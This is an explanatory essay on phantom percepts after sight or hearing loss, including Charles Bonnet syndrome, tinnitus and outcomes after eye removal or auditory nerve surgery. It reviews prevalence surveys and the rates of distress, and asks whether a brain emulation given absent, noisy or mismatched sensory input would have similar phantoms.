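# Hallucinations and phantom percepts from missing or corrupted sensory input, in patients and in brain emulations

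## What phantom percepts are and what a brain emulation is

In 1760 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet briefly described his grandfather's hallucinations in a book on the faculties of the mind, the *Essai analytique sur les facultés de l'âme*. His grandfather, Charles Lullin, was a magistrate in his late eighties who had undergone cataract operations on both eyes and was practically blind. LITFL's *Charles Bonnet*, a page on a medical education site, reproduces the French passage. Bonnet describes a man of sound health, judgement and memory who, while wide awake and with nothing outside to prompt it, sees men, women, birds, carriages and buildings in front of him. The figures approach, draw back, shrink, grow, vanish and return. Bonnet compared his grandfather's brain to a theatre whose stage machinery puts on scenes that the spectator does not expect.

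The figures Lullin saw made no sound, and the tapestries in his apartment seemed to change, according to *Review of Risk Factors, Pathophysiology, Management Principles, and Role of Medications*. He knew that none of it was real. Bonnet himself had poor sight for most of his life and had similar visions in old age. The Swiss neurologist Georges de Morsier later named the condition after Bonnet. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Another Cause of Visual Hallucinations* dates the naming to the 1930s, while StatPearls' *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, a reference article for clinicians, dates it to the 1960s.

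Charles Bonnet syndrome is a condition in which people have visual hallucinations after sight loss, without dementia or a psychiatric illness. Definitions differ slightly. StatPearls requires documented sight loss and complex hallucinations, while LITFL treats sight loss as usual but not essential. By any definition, the syndrome is common among people with badly damaged sight. People who lose hearing often have phantom sounds.

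### The terms

A hallucination is a perception-like experience with no matching external stimulus. The American Psychiatric Association's definition adds that it has "the clarity and impact of a real perception" (quoted in Altieri and Battaglini, 2026, *Beyond Hyperexcitability*). Seeing a burglar against a bare wall is a hallucination, but mistaking a coat on a hook for a burglar is an illusion, because it misperceives a stimulus that is there. "Stimulus" here means something in the world, such as light or sound, and not a signal on a nerve. If a diseased eye fires by itself and the person sees sparks, the sparks are a hallucination, even though a signal travelled to the brain.

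A phantom percept is a hallucination in a sense that has lost some or all of its input. Lullin's carriages were phantom percepts. So is tinnitus in someone with hearing loss, who hears ringing, buzzing or hissing that has no external source. StatPearls compares the two and adds a third example, the pain that amputees feel in a missing limb.

Simple hallucinations are lights, colours, patterns or tones. Complex ones are recognisable things, such as faces, figures, animals and scenery in vision, or voices and music in hearing. Altieri and Battaglini count geometric patterns as complex, but it makes more sense to call them simple because they don't depict anything.

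Insight means knowing, while hallucinating, that what one perceives is not real. Lullin had it, and clinicians use it to tell Charles Bonnet syndrome from psychosis. Altieri and Battaglini note that many patients are confused at first about whether what they see is real, particularly when the image suits its surroundings (for example, a strange cat on the sofa is more convincing than a carriage in the bedroom).

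Bonnet had thought about what insight depends on. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Analytical Essay on the Faculties of the Soul*, a review of the English translation of his book, describes the imaginary statue he used, which comes to life through smell alone. Bonnet argued that the statue could not tell dreaming from waking, because motion in a sense organ has the same effect on the soul whether it comes from outside or from within. He thought people can tell the difference by comparing what they remember from before they slept with what they find when they wake. Lullin could compare his visions with a lifetime of ordinary sight and check them by touch and hearing.

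### What the eye and ear send in darkness and silence

Light falls on the photoreceptors of the retina, at the back of the eye. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The nerve leads to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. From there, signals go to the primary visual cortex and then to more specialised areas, including one that responds especially to faces.

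The route for sound has more stages. In the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, a membrane separates sound by frequency, so high tones move one end and low tones the other. About 3,500 inner hair cells pick up the movement, and between 10 and 30 nerve fibres contact each of them, according to *Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* (2014). The auditory nerve carries the signals to the brainstem, and they then pass through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and the thalamus to the auditory cortex. The layout by frequency persists at every stage, so each fibre has a place on a map of pitch.

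Nerve cells signal by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and many of them fire spikes when no stimulus is present. This spontaneous activity is common in the eye and ear. Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila (2017), in *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, compare two classes of ganglion cell: On cells, which fire more when light increases, and Off cells, which fire less. In a primate retina in darkness, Off cells of the kind they discuss fire about 20 times a second, while the matching On cells fire less than once every two seconds. In anaesthetised cats, both classes fire freely in the dark. Takeshita and colleagues leave open whether the species, the anaesthetic or the recording method explains the difference (the primate retinas were recorded outside the eye). *Rhythmic Ganglion Cell Activity in Bleached and Blind Adult Mouse Retinas* reports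 an average of 13 spikes a second in darkness, with little difference between the classes.

A row of zeros on the optic nerve does not represent black. An Off cell fires steadily in the dark and falls quiet when light arrives, so its silence signals light, whereas an On cell's silence signals darkness. With every fibre at zero, the two classes signal light and darkness for the same patch of the world. Judging by the primate figures, no ordinary scene would produce that combination.

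Auditory nerve fibres also fire without any sound, at rates from about zero to over 100 spikes a second. *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss in Gerbil* gives the usual division into three groups: above 18 spikes a second, between 0.5 and 18, and below 0.5. *Animal models of spontaneous activity in the healthy and impaired auditory system* recounts that the hearing researcher Liberman raised cats in a soundproof room to rule out past noise as an influence on these rates, and still found the fast group. The simulated human ear in *Models optimized for real-world tasks* has 32,000 fibres, 60 per cent of them in the fast group. At 18 spikes a second or more, those 19,200 fibres alone would send more than 345,000 spikes every second in silence.

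Darkness and silence are ordinary inputs that the brain receives every night. Healthy eyes and ears keep sending signals even then, so zero signal on the nerve is a deeper loss. Some evidence suggests that this difference affects what a listener hears. Cutting the auditory nerve removes everything the cochlea sends, yet it does not reliably end tinnitus and sometimes makes it worse, according to *Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis*. There is similar evidence from a drug that only lowers the resting signal. In *Salicylate decreases the spontaneous firing rate of guinea pig auditory nerve fibres*, Wallace, Sumner and colleagues (2021) injected guinea pigs with the active ingredient of aspirin, large doses of which can cause temporary tinnitus in people. The median firing rate fell by 32 spikes a second. The study recorded from nerve fibres, however, and no one knows what the guinea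 pigs heard.

### Two explanations

According to *Charles Bonnet Syndrome With Superimposed Delirium*, Bonnet thought his grandfather hallucinated because the visual parts of his brain stayed active after his eyes stopped stimulating them. Researchers now call the loss of a brain region's normal nerve signals deafferentation, and they have two main accounts of what happens next.

In the first, the brain becomes more sensitive. Nerve cells tend to keep their average activity near a set level, so when they receive less input they slowly strengthen their connections until they fire about as much as before, a process called homeostatic plasticity. Hearing researchers use the term central gain for the factor by which the brain amplifies what a sense organ sends. Suppose a cell loses half its input and doubles its sensitivity. Its response to the remaining input returns to normal, but it also responds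 twice as strongly to its neighbours' stray firing, which no stimulus caused. With enough gain, the stray firing could drive the cell by itself, and the person would hear a tone or see a light. There is good evidence from animals that gain rises when input is lost. After noise damage the cochlea sends less, while the inferior colliculus and the auditory cortex respond more strongly than before to sounds above threshold. It is less certain that the extra gain causes tinnitus, and *Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* lists several rival mechanisms. Gain alone also does little to explain complex hallucinations, such as the carriages Lullin saw.

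The second account treats the cortex as a generative model, a system that can produce likely sensory patterns from its own internal states. On this view, known as predictive processing, the brain perceives by predicting what is out there and correcting the prediction against the incoming signal. When the signal weakens or becomes unreliable, it corrects the prediction less, and the person may see what the brain predicted. This would explain why hallucinations can contain complex content such as faces and buildings, which the brain has learned to expect from a lifetime of seeing. Altieri and Battaglini lean toward this account. They point out that only a minority of people with damaged sight ever hallucinate, that the images are too orderly to come from random firing alone, and that hallucinations come and go while the damage remains. They conclude that lost input is necessary for the syndrome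 but not sufficient.

These are good objections to the claim that raised sensitivity is the full explanation, but it could still be part of one. The two accounts are compatible, since a cortex could both amplify its own activity and lose the evidence that would correct it, and either could lead to errors. At least one computer model of the syndrome includes both. The accounts do imply different causes for a given hallucination, and so different changes to prevent it.

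### What a brain emulation is and why it needs input

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's function closely enough to behave as that brain would. It must also copy the brain's architecture, so Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, does not count a language model as a brain model, even though it can finish a sentence as a person would. There is no official list of required parts, but he proposes a minimum: a wiring diagram of the connections between nerve cells (a connectome), certain other cell types and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate modelling of the cells' activity, and plasticity, meaning that the wiring changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Schons, an enthusiast who used to find the idea absurd, now finds it plausible that a human brain, with its 86 billion nerve cells, will run on a computer within the next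 few decades.

He pictures the emulation in a virtual body, and something like that is hard to avoid because a brain scan doesn't record the brain's surroundings. In the model, the optic and auditory nerve fibres have nothing at the far end, but the software needs a value for each fibre at every time step. The builder can simulate a retina and show it a virtual scene, or skip the retina and write spikes directly onto the optic nerve. Leaving the values blank also sets the input, because most software treats a blank as zero. The hearing model with 32,000 fibres per ear is an example of a careful substitute for sensory input. It is an artificial network for everyday hearing tasks, not an emulation, but its builders gave it simulated nerve spikes that included the resting activity of all three groups of fibre.

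A builder can get an emulation's sensory input wrong in three ways. One is absent input, where the sensory nerves carry no signals. For vision, this would mean an emulation with every optic-nerve fibre at zero. The nearest human case is the loss of an eye. Altieri and Battaglini retell Cohn's case of a man who lost his left eye in an explosion and afterwards saw misshapen clouds coming from the empty socket. For hearing, it would mean an emulation with no simulated cochlea, and the human equivalent is a severed auditory nerve. Many patients with phantom percepts still receive some input, because macular degeneration and glaucoma usually leave part of the signal intact. Much of the human evidence therefore concerns reduced input and applies to absent input only by extension.

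Noisy input means random signals. One visual example is retinal disease, in which ganglion cells fire more than before once photoreceptors die. Margolis and Detwiler (2010) review the animal evidence in *Cellular Origin of Spontaneous Ganglion Cell Spike Activity* and expect this activity to add noise to the signals the eye sends to the brain. This noise may cause some of the flashes that patients see. In mice the extra firing is rhythmic, so it is only approximately random. In hearing, resting activity in the auditory nerve already looks random. In cats, the timing of each spike is roughly independent of the one before, apart from a short recovery time. Random spikes at natural resting rates are therefore equivalent to silence. They become faulty input when the rates are wrong, for instance if a programmer sets every simulated fibre to fire at 100 spikes a second.

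Mismatched input has a pattern that does not fit the brain's wiring, its other senses or its own movements. A visual example is a camera picture that stays still when the emulation turns its simulated eyes. An auditory example is recorded speech with its frequencies assigned to the wrong fibres, so that a high tone arrives on the part of the pitch map that normally handles low ones. The difference between illusion and hallucination matters here because the scene and the recording are real. An emulation that heard the speech as a hiss would have an illusion, and if it also heard a second voice that nobody had recorded, it would have a hallucination as well.

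The question is whether a brain emulation with absent, noisy or mismatched visual and auditory input would have phantom percepts, and whether these would distress it. Nobody has built a human brain emulation, so this can't be tested directly. The evidence comes from patients, volunteers, animals and much simpler models, and applying it to an emulation requires further argument. The definition of a hallucination also includes the word "experience", and Schons grants that nobody yet understands how the firing of nerve cells relates to consciousness. Even if an emulation showed the activity that goes with a phantom voice and complained of the voice, people might still disagree about whether it had heard one.

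## Surveys of people who lost sight or hearing

A sizeable minority of people who lose much of their sight see things that are not there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. *The prevalence of Charles-Bonnet syndrome in ophthalmic patients* (Boden, Christoph and colleagues, 2025) pooled 49 studies of 20,303 eye patients, some of whom still saw fairly well, and found the syndrome in 10.2 per cent. *Prevalence of Charles Bonnet syndrome in low vision* (Subhi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies of 4,521 people with badly damaged sight and found it in 19.7 per cent. Even with the best glasses, most of these people could read with their better eye from 6 metres only what a normal eye can read from 18.

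Tinnitus is at least as common, and it also affects many people with good hearing. Two large surveys of middle-aged and older adults found it in 21 per cent of participants in Britain and 26 per cent in Germany.

### How common Charles Bonnet syndrome is, and in whom

The 11 studies behind the one-in-five figure found the syndrome in anywhere from 0.8 to 63 per cent of patients. Subhi and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average stayed between 16.9 and 22.5 per cent when any one study was left out, so it is fairly stable, but it may be far off for any particular clinic.

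Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ask about hallucinations. The 63 per cent comes from a British eye clinic, where Menon questioned 48 patients who had a tenth of normal acuity or less in the better eye. Menon first asked an open question about symptoms other than poor sight, then put a leading question to those who had not mentioned hallucinations. In a comparison group of 48 elderly patients with good sight, none had complex hallucinations. The 0.8 per cent comes from a Japanese clinic, where Shiraishi and colleagues asked a single screening question and a psychiatrist then interviewed those who said yes. Their criteria included a complex hallucination in the past four weeks, so someone whose visions had stopped two months earlier might not have counted.

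A Danish study shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition, even within one group of patients. In *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people whether they had ever seen things that were not really there, and 45 (11.5 per cent) said yes. For 26 of the 45, the experiences were simple hallucinations, illusions, or floaters and shadows from inside the eye. Another eight had complex hallucinations only while falling asleep or waking up. The remaining 11, or 2.8 per cent of everyone asked, had Charles Bonnet syndrome.

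*Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024) also counted simple hallucinations, and found the syndrome in 13 of 50 German patients, or 26 per cent. Only 50 of the 194 people who attended the clinic met the study's criteria and agreed to take part, and people who had hallucinations may have been more willing to agree.

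Reported rates also depend on where researchers find their patients. Altieri and Battaglini's review gives a rate of 2.8 per cent for glaucoma patients at university clinics and 20.1 per cent for those at vision rehabilitation centres. For macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina, Niazi, Krogh Nielsen and colleagues found a rate of 31.6 per cent among visitors to rehabilitation centres in *Prevalence of Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients with age-related macular degeneration*. People who go to such centres tend to have worse sight and may also be the most troubled by their condition.

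This makes the best-known global figure shaky. Subhi and colleagues multiplied their 19.7 per cent by the roughly 240 million people worldwide with at least moderate visual impairment and estimated that 47.2 million have the syndrome. Most of their patients came from clinics in rich countries, but more than half of the 240 million live in South and East Asia, where only two of the 11 studies took place, one in India and one in Japan. The Indian study surveyed the general population of two districts and found that 15.6 per cent of people whose sight was impaired by cataract reported hallucinations, so the global figure could still be roughly right.

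Surveys also undercount hallucinations because some patients don't report them. Ten of the 13 German patients had never consulted a doctor about their hallucinations, and only three of the 11 Danish patients had told family or a health professional. One of the Danes was afraid to tell anybody. To encourage reporting, several teams began by telling patients that other people with poor sight see such things. This may lead people who would otherwise keep quiet to report hallucinations, but it may also lead a patient to count a coat that once looked like a man as one. Follow-up interviews can remove these false positives, but they don't correct the answers of patients who said no out of embarrassment.

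The risk of visual hallucinations seems to depend more on the degree of sight loss than on the disease that caused it. *The Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, a Dutch study from 1995, found the syndrome in 11 per cent of 300 low-vision patients. The risk was higher in people over 64 and in those whose better eye had an acuity of 0.3 or less, where 1 is normal. It did not vary significantly with diagnosis, sex, marital status or social circumstances. Gordon's survey of 2,565 Canadians, the largest of the studies that Subhi and colleagues pooled, also linked the risk to the extent of sight loss and found no link to the diagnosis. In another pooled study, by Jackson and colleagues, the strongest predictor was poor contrast sensitivity, meaning difficulty telling similar shades apart.

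Researchers are less sure whether the rate of hallucinations varies with age and sex. Boden and colleagues found that it varied with both, but Elflein and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between visually impaired Germans above and below 40. They found no hallucinations at any age in a comparison group with normal sight.

The cataract cases are particularly informative because a cataract clouds the lens but doesn't necessarily harm the retina. The patient's optic nerve still carries plenty of signals, but with less detail and contrast. If these patients hallucinate too, losing information may be enough to cause hallucinations, even without losing nerve signals. The evidence is thin, though, because three of the 11 Danish patients also had macular degeneration and most of the 11 could still see quite well.

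### What people see, and when it starts

Animals were the most common hallucination among the 13 patients Christoph and colleagues interviewed. Eight saw animals, animal-like creatures or monsters, and six patients mentioned cats. Four saw people or body parts, and four saw patterns or colours, with some patients seeing more than one kind of thing. The hallucinations recurred in every case. The Danish patients' hallucinations were just as varied. One patient saw a blue wire fence over walls, objects and people, including during the interview. Others saw a red dog at the edge of vision, still pictures of living and dead relatives, or moving vehicles. One saw detailed roads that did not exist whenever they drove in the evening or at night.

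According to Altieri and Battaglini, the images tend to appear in the lost part of the visual field. They report that 72 per cent of hallucinations are in colour, 63 per cent involve movement and 85 per cent appear in the centre of the visual field. The central location makes sense if many patients have macular degeneration. They also write that patients see the images clearly despite their poor sight. The German interviews only partly support this claim, since four patients found the images clearer than their normal sight, six found them less clear, and the rest found them equally clear or variable.

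Most episodes are short. Eleven of the 13 German patients put theirs at a few seconds, and many of the Danes at about ten, although one saw a pattern of rhomboids and rosettes for hours and sometimes all day. Altieri and Battaglini give 1 to 60 minutes as the most common length. Nobody timed these episodes, and patients estimated their length from memory, sometimes years after the experiences began.

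Researchers also disagree about the effect of light. Six of the German patients hallucinated mainly in bright surroundings and three in dim light. Most earlier studies had found the reverse, and the Danish patients mostly had their visions in the afternoon or evening. Altieri and Battaglini list both strong light and darkness among the triggers, along with tiredness, stress and isolation. They say that moving into better light, blinking, looking straight at the image or walking up to it can stop an episode.

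All 13 German patients hallucinated only with their eyes open. If hallucinations simply increased as input fell, closing the eyes should make them worse. Closing the eyes may change the state of the visual cortex in other ways, the brain may need some visual signal to misread, or people may not expect to see anything with their eyes closed. Thirteen patients are too few to be conclusive, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a complete loss of signal causes the worst hallucinations.

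The delay before the first hallucination varies from weeks to years. *Functional MRI study in a case of Charles Bonnet syndrome* (Vacchiano, Tonon and colleagues, 2019) describes a 62-year-old man with an inherited disease of the optic nerve who lost the sight of his good eye over a short period. One month later he saw tiny, moving red and blue cartoons. In the Danish study, one patient began to hallucinate about eight months after their sight failed, another after a year and a half, and a third after about four years. A fourth said that the sight loss and the hallucinations both began six months before the interview.

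If nerve cells slowly raise their sensitivity after losing input, hallucinations should start after a delay. But cataracts and most retinal diseases get worse gradually, so the delay could also be the time the patient's sight took to become bad enough. Sudden losses are a better test, and the one-month delay in one man is consistent with slow adjustment but doesn't prove it. Altieri and Battaglini add that hallucinations often begin when sight drops suddenly or fluctuates.

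A year after his sight loss, the same man began to see blue and white flashes when he heard unexpected sounds. When Vacchiano and colleagues played him six claps at irregular intervals in a brain scanner, he reported five flashes. Regular beeps, which he could predict, produced none. So a phantom in one sense can depend on input from another, at least in someone who, like him, has damaged sight and mild hearing loss.

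### Tinnitus and measured hearing loss

The British survey used UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers who were mostly between 40 and 70. Hobeika, Fillingim and colleagues (2025), in *Tinnitus risk factors and its evolution over time*, found tinnitus in 21.3 per cent of 192,993 people. About half of those with tinnitus heard it only some of the time, but 7.9 per cent of all participants heard it all the time. Volunteers for such projects tend to be healthier than the general population, and the team lists memory errors as another possible bias.

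Hearing was by far the best predictor of who had tinnitus. Among people who had never had it, 20.1 per cent said they had difficulty hearing, compared with 67.9 per cent of those who had it all the time. However, people with constant ringing may blame it for hearing trouble they would otherwise not notice. When Biobank measured how well people understood speech against noise, the two groups differed by only about half a decibel on average. Hobeika and colleagues trained a statistical model on 101 facts about each person, from sleep to income. It explained 12.5 per cent of the variation in how often people heard tinnitus, nearly all of it through hearing, but failed to predict whose tinnitus would come or go over the next nine years.

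The German survey is smaller but better on this point because the researchers measured everyone's hearing in a soundproof booth. *Tinnitus Prevalence in the Adult Population* (Hackenberg, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reports on participants in the Gutenberg Health Study, who were drawn at random from the residents' register of Mainz and its surroundings. Of the 4,942 people included, 26.1 per cent said yes when asked whether they suffered from ringing in the ears. The rate rose with hearing impairment, from 21.6 per cent in people with none to 31.2 per cent with mild, 34.2 per cent with moderate and 38.5 per cent with moderately severe impairment. Of the 14 people with severe impairment, 11 had tinnitus.

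In the Mainz study, about two thirds of the people with measurable hearing impairment had no tinnitus. Likewise, most people with sight loss don't have phantom sights. About half of the people with tinnitus had no hearing impairment on the standard measure, which averages four pitches up to 4 kilohertz in the better ear and so misses damage at higher pitches or on one side. People with tinnitus did hear worse from 4 kilohertz upwards, by 5 to 15 decibels on average. Some of those with tinnitus but no measured impairment probably have damage that the standard measure cannot detect.

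As with Charles Bonnet syndrome, the measured rate of tinnitus depends on how the question is worded. Hackenberg and colleagues asked a broad question, but when they counted only people who rated their tinnitus at 3 or more on a six-point scale of burden, the rate fell to 9.8 per cent. A German telephone survey in 1999 had found 3.9 per cent.

A survey that questions people once cannot prove that hearing loss causes tinnitus, because loud noise or a drug might cause both by separate routes, and both become more common with age. The Mainz team found that age made no difference once they took hearing and sex into account. The pitch of the tinnitus is a better clue. According to *Tinnitus*, a review of findings in animals and humans, people with measurable hearing loss hear their tinnitus at the pitches where they have lost hearing, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the two were unrelated.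 Visual hallucinations similarly tend to appear in the blind part of the field. After noise damage, people most often match their tinnitus to a tone of 3 kilohertz. Researchers still disagree about whether the pitch lies at the edge of the damaged range or well inside it.

The rate of tinnitus may not keep rising as hearing gets worse. In Mainz, three of the seven people with complete hearing loss had tinnitus, a lower share than in the group with severe loss, although both groups were tiny. *Predictors of Preoperative Tinnitus in Unilateral Sporadic Vestibular Schwannoma* reports that, among people with a benign tumour on the nerve that serves hearing and balance, about 60 per cent of those with good hearing had tinnitus, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had lost all hearing on the tumour side.

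Tinnitus is common among candidates for cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. *Analysis of a Cochlear Implant Database* reports it in 55.8 per cent of 172 candidates, and those with tinnitus had somewhat better hearing in the other ear than those without. *Effects of auditory rehabilitation with cochlear implant on tinnitus prevalence and distress* reports rates of 69.6 per cent for people deaf in both ears and 82.1 per cent for people deaf in one, and cites other studies with figures from 22 to 94 per cent. These people had sought treatment, some perhaps partly because of their tinnitus, so the rates are probably higher than among deaf people in general.

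### Musical hallucinations

Some people with hearing loss hear music that isn't playing, often songs or hymns they have known for years. It can be so convincing that they look for a radio or blame a neighbour before they realise that nobody else hears it. This is the closest equivalent in hearing to Lullin's carriages, because the brain produces something formed and familiar, unlike the plain tone of tinnitus. Most of the patients doctors have described are elderly and hard of hearing.

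The evidence is much weaker than for tinnitus, because most of it comes from case reports and small clinic series, which cannot give a reliable rate for the population. The large surveys would mostly miss the condition, since someone who hears a choir could truthfully say no when the Mainz team asks whether they suffer from ringing in the ears. Many surveys of Charles Bonnet syndrome would also miss it, because they exclude anyone who hallucinates in another sense as well.

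That exclusion matters because sight and hearing often fail together in old age. Vacchiano and colleagues note that people who have lost both are more likely to have Charles Bonnet syndrome. Christoph and colleagues mention a variant called "CBS plus", in which the visions come with matching sounds. Excluding such patients helps researchers avoid counting people with psychosis, but it also removes the patients who most resemble a brain deprived of both senses at once.

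### People born blind or deaf

Tinnitus seems to be rare in people who have never heard. *Lateralization Pattern of the Weber Tuning Fork Test* cites clinical studies that found none in people born deaf in one ear, and work by Lee and colleagues that found none in the deaf ear of adults who had lost hearing on one side before the age of 20. Among implant candidates who are deaf in one ear, the rate is 82 per cent. The candidates had sought treatment, which probably raises the figure, but the gap is still very large. On its face, this suggests that the brain has to learn to hear before it can produce a phantom sound, and that this learning takes a long time.

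*Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis*, a 2026 report of a scientific meeting, raises the possibility that people born deaf instead have the same kind of internally generated activity but never identify it as a sound. Someone who has had it since birth has no silence to compare it with and may have no reason to mention it. Surveys record only what people report, so they cannot show whether the activity is absent or just not recognized as sound. The age limit of 20 gives some support to the idea that it is absent, though, since a person who goes deaf in one ear at 15 knows what sound and silence are like and still has a working ear for comparison. Research on tinnitus in profoundly deaf people is patchy. *Experience of tinnitus in adults who have severe-to-profound hearing loss* (Alzahrani, Sereda and colleagues, 2022) notes that clinical guidelines offer little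 direction for this group, including those who were deaf before they learned to speak.

There seems to be no comparable survey of people born blind, partly because definitions of Charles Bonnet syndrome usually require sight loss, which excludes people who never saw. Subhi and colleagues also restricted their main analysis to adults aged 40 and over, because they thought childhood sight loss might relate to hallucinations in a different and more complicated way. They mention growing evidence that researchers have underestimated the syndrome in children and in people with inherited eye diseases. Many of these people could see for some years first, so this evidence does not settle the question for people born blind.

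People born blind presumably do not see phantom cats, because their brains never learned what a cat looks like. It is harder to guess whether they have simple phantoms, such as flashes. If they do, they might struggle, like people born deaf, to recognise what they were experiencing.

### After removal of an eye or cutting of the auditory nerve

*Phantom Eye Syndrome*, a review, describes the main operations for removing an eye. One removes the whole eyeball and separates all its connections, while another empties the eye but leaves its outer wall and the optic nerve. Both remove the retina, so that eye sends nothing to the brain. In *Prevalence, temporal course and risk factors for phantom eye symptoms*, Brown, Hope-Stone and colleagues (2023) studied 105 people who had had an eye removed because of melanoma. They describe phantom sights and phantom pain as common in such patients, and point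 out that studies which question patients only once cannot show how the symptoms develop over time. Cohn described seven people with visual sensations from missing or useless eyes, including the man who saw misshapen clouds coming from his empty socket. These cases show that such phantoms happen but give no rate, because Cohn wrote about people who had them.

Full Charles Bonnet syndrome after the loss of sight in one eye seems to be much rarer, or at least doctors rarely publish it. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss* reports a literature search that found only nine earlier cases. Both findings could be right if most phantoms after eye removal are simple, since the syndrome usually requires complex images. Complex phantoms may also be rare because each side of the visual cortex receives signals from both eyes, so one good eye still gives the cortex plenty of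 input. By contrast, the optic nerve disease of the man who saw cartoons usually damages both nerves. Vacchiano and colleagues cite a study that found Charles Bonnet syndrome in 10 of 190 people with the disease, or about 5 per cent. That is well below the one in five for low vision generally, but this disease often strikes young adults, and differences in method could account for some of the gap.

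The evidence for hearing comes from patients with vestibular schwannomas, the tumours discussed above. Surgeons removing these tumours sometimes cut the auditory nerve and sometimes save it. Most patients have tinnitus before surgery, and outcomes afterwards vary widely. *Diagnostics and therapy of vestibular schwannomas* describes a survey of 242 patients, of whom 171 had tinnitus before the operation. *Vestibular Schwannoma and Tinnitus* reviews a study by Zhang and colleagues of 237 patients with tinnitus and 90 without. *Predictive factors of tinnitus after vestibular schwannoma surgery* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month follow-up of 129 patients with tinnitus and 44 without. *Changes in tinnitus after vestibular schwannoma surgery* reports the best outcomes of the four.

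| Source | Gone (%) | Better (%) | Unchanged (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in tinnitus after vestibular schwannoma surgery* | 45.2 | 32.2 | 22.6 together with worse | |
| *Diagnostics and therapy of vestibular schwannomas* | 25.5 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 9.9, including new cases |
| Zhang and colleagues, in *Vestibular Schwannoma and Tinnitus* | 44.7 together with better | | 35.9 | 19.4 |
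| You and colleagues | 12.4 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 29.5 |

Among patients who had no tinnitus before surgery, 22.2 per cent developed it in Zhang's study and 18.2 per cent in the study by You and colleagues. Both figures combine cases where surgeons cut the nerve with cases where they kept it, but the survey of 242 patients separated them. Of the 171 with tinnitus, surgeons had cut the nerve in 85 and kept it in 86, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many had tinnitus afterwards. If only a signal from the damaged ear sustained the tinnitus, cutting the nerve should have ended it far more often than keeping the nerve did.

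Other results suggest that cutting the nerve may help some patients. In Zhang's study, surgeons operated either through the inner ear, which destroys hearing on that side, or from behind it. Tinnitus improved in 48.4 per cent of patients and worsened in 15.1 per cent after surgery through the inner ear, compared with 37.2 and 28.2 per cent after surgery from behind it. *Does Attempt at Hearing Preservation Microsurgery of Vestibular Schwannoma Affect Postoperative Tinnitus?* found no new tinnitus in any patient whose nerve the surgeon had cut. All four new cases followed attempts to save the nerve, and in three of them the nerve survived but the patient lost the hearing in that ear. With only four new cases, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Tinnitus also disappeared in six of the eight ears that were already deaf before surgery.

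*Tinnitus after treatment of vestibular schwannoma*, a systematic review from 2025, reports that the effect of cutting the nerve is uncertain. The studies it covers couldn't be sorted by what had happened to the nerve, because most combined different methods or left out that detail. Surgeons are also more likely to give up the nerve when the tumour is large or the hearing has already gone, and either could affect tinnitus independently. Patients normally still have input from the other ear, which reaches the auditory cortex on both sides. Still, the review notes that the worst outcomes may occur in people who keep the nerve and lose the hearing. If so, a damaged nerve that still reaches the brain could be more likely to leave someone with a phantom sound than no nerve.

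## How often phantom percepts cause distress

Phantom percepts do not greatly trouble most people who have them. In the largest survey of Charles Bonnet syndrome, about a third of participants found their hallucinations mainly unpleasant, and fewer than a quarter of British adults with tinnitus had moderate or severe distress. For the minority who suffer, though, a phantom can ruin sleep, mood and everyday life. The strength of the phantom only partly explains why some people suffer and others don't.

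### Reactions to visual hallucinations

Doctors have traditionally regarded Charles Bonnet syndrome as harmless, and some surveys support this view. *An overview of psychological and social factors in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues, 2021) describes a questionnaire study of 360 patients in which more than 70 per cent neither feared nor enjoyed their hallucinations and about a quarter found them unpleasant. That leaves few who liked them, although Jones and colleagues say that pleasant reactions are not uncommon. Altieri and Battaglini also say that reactions are often neutral or positive, whereas hallucinations in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder typically cause distress.

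Cox and ffytche (2014) reported worse outcomes in *Negative outcome Charles Bonnet Syndrome*. They sent a questionnaire to 4,000 members of the Macular Society, a British charity for people with disease of the central retina, and 492 people with hallucinations described them. According to *Visual hallucinations more common than previously thought*, a summary from ffytche's university, King's College London, 32 per cent found the hallucinations predominantly unpleasant, distressing and negative, which Cox and ffytche called "negative outcome" Charles Bonnet syndrome. When the hallucinations first appeared, 38 per cent had found them startling, terrifying or frightening. Some 46 per cent said that hallucinations affected their daily tasks, so at least a few people had practical trouble with them without finding them mainly unpleasant. The hallucinations had lasted five years or more in 80 per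 cent of cases, which contradicts the common view that the syndrome soon passes.

Later surveys have found higher rates of distress. Higgins, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional well-being in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, asked 126 people Cox and ffytche's questions, along with others. Fifty-five per cent rated the effect on their lives as negative, and nobody chose "very pleasant". McCready, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, summarise a survey of 115 veterans, who mostly reacted with fear, confusion and distress, although some felt fascination or pleasure. They also cite ffytche's estimate that between a third and a half of people with the syndrome find it distressing and seek further help.

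Higgins and colleagues recruited mainly through sight charities and social media, and people whose hallucinations upset them have more reason to respond. Cox and ffytche's sample has the same problem to a lesser degree. On the other hand, people who are ashamed of their hallucinations may avoid surveys. A third is a reasonable estimate of the proportion who are distressed, but the true figure could be a quarter or a half.

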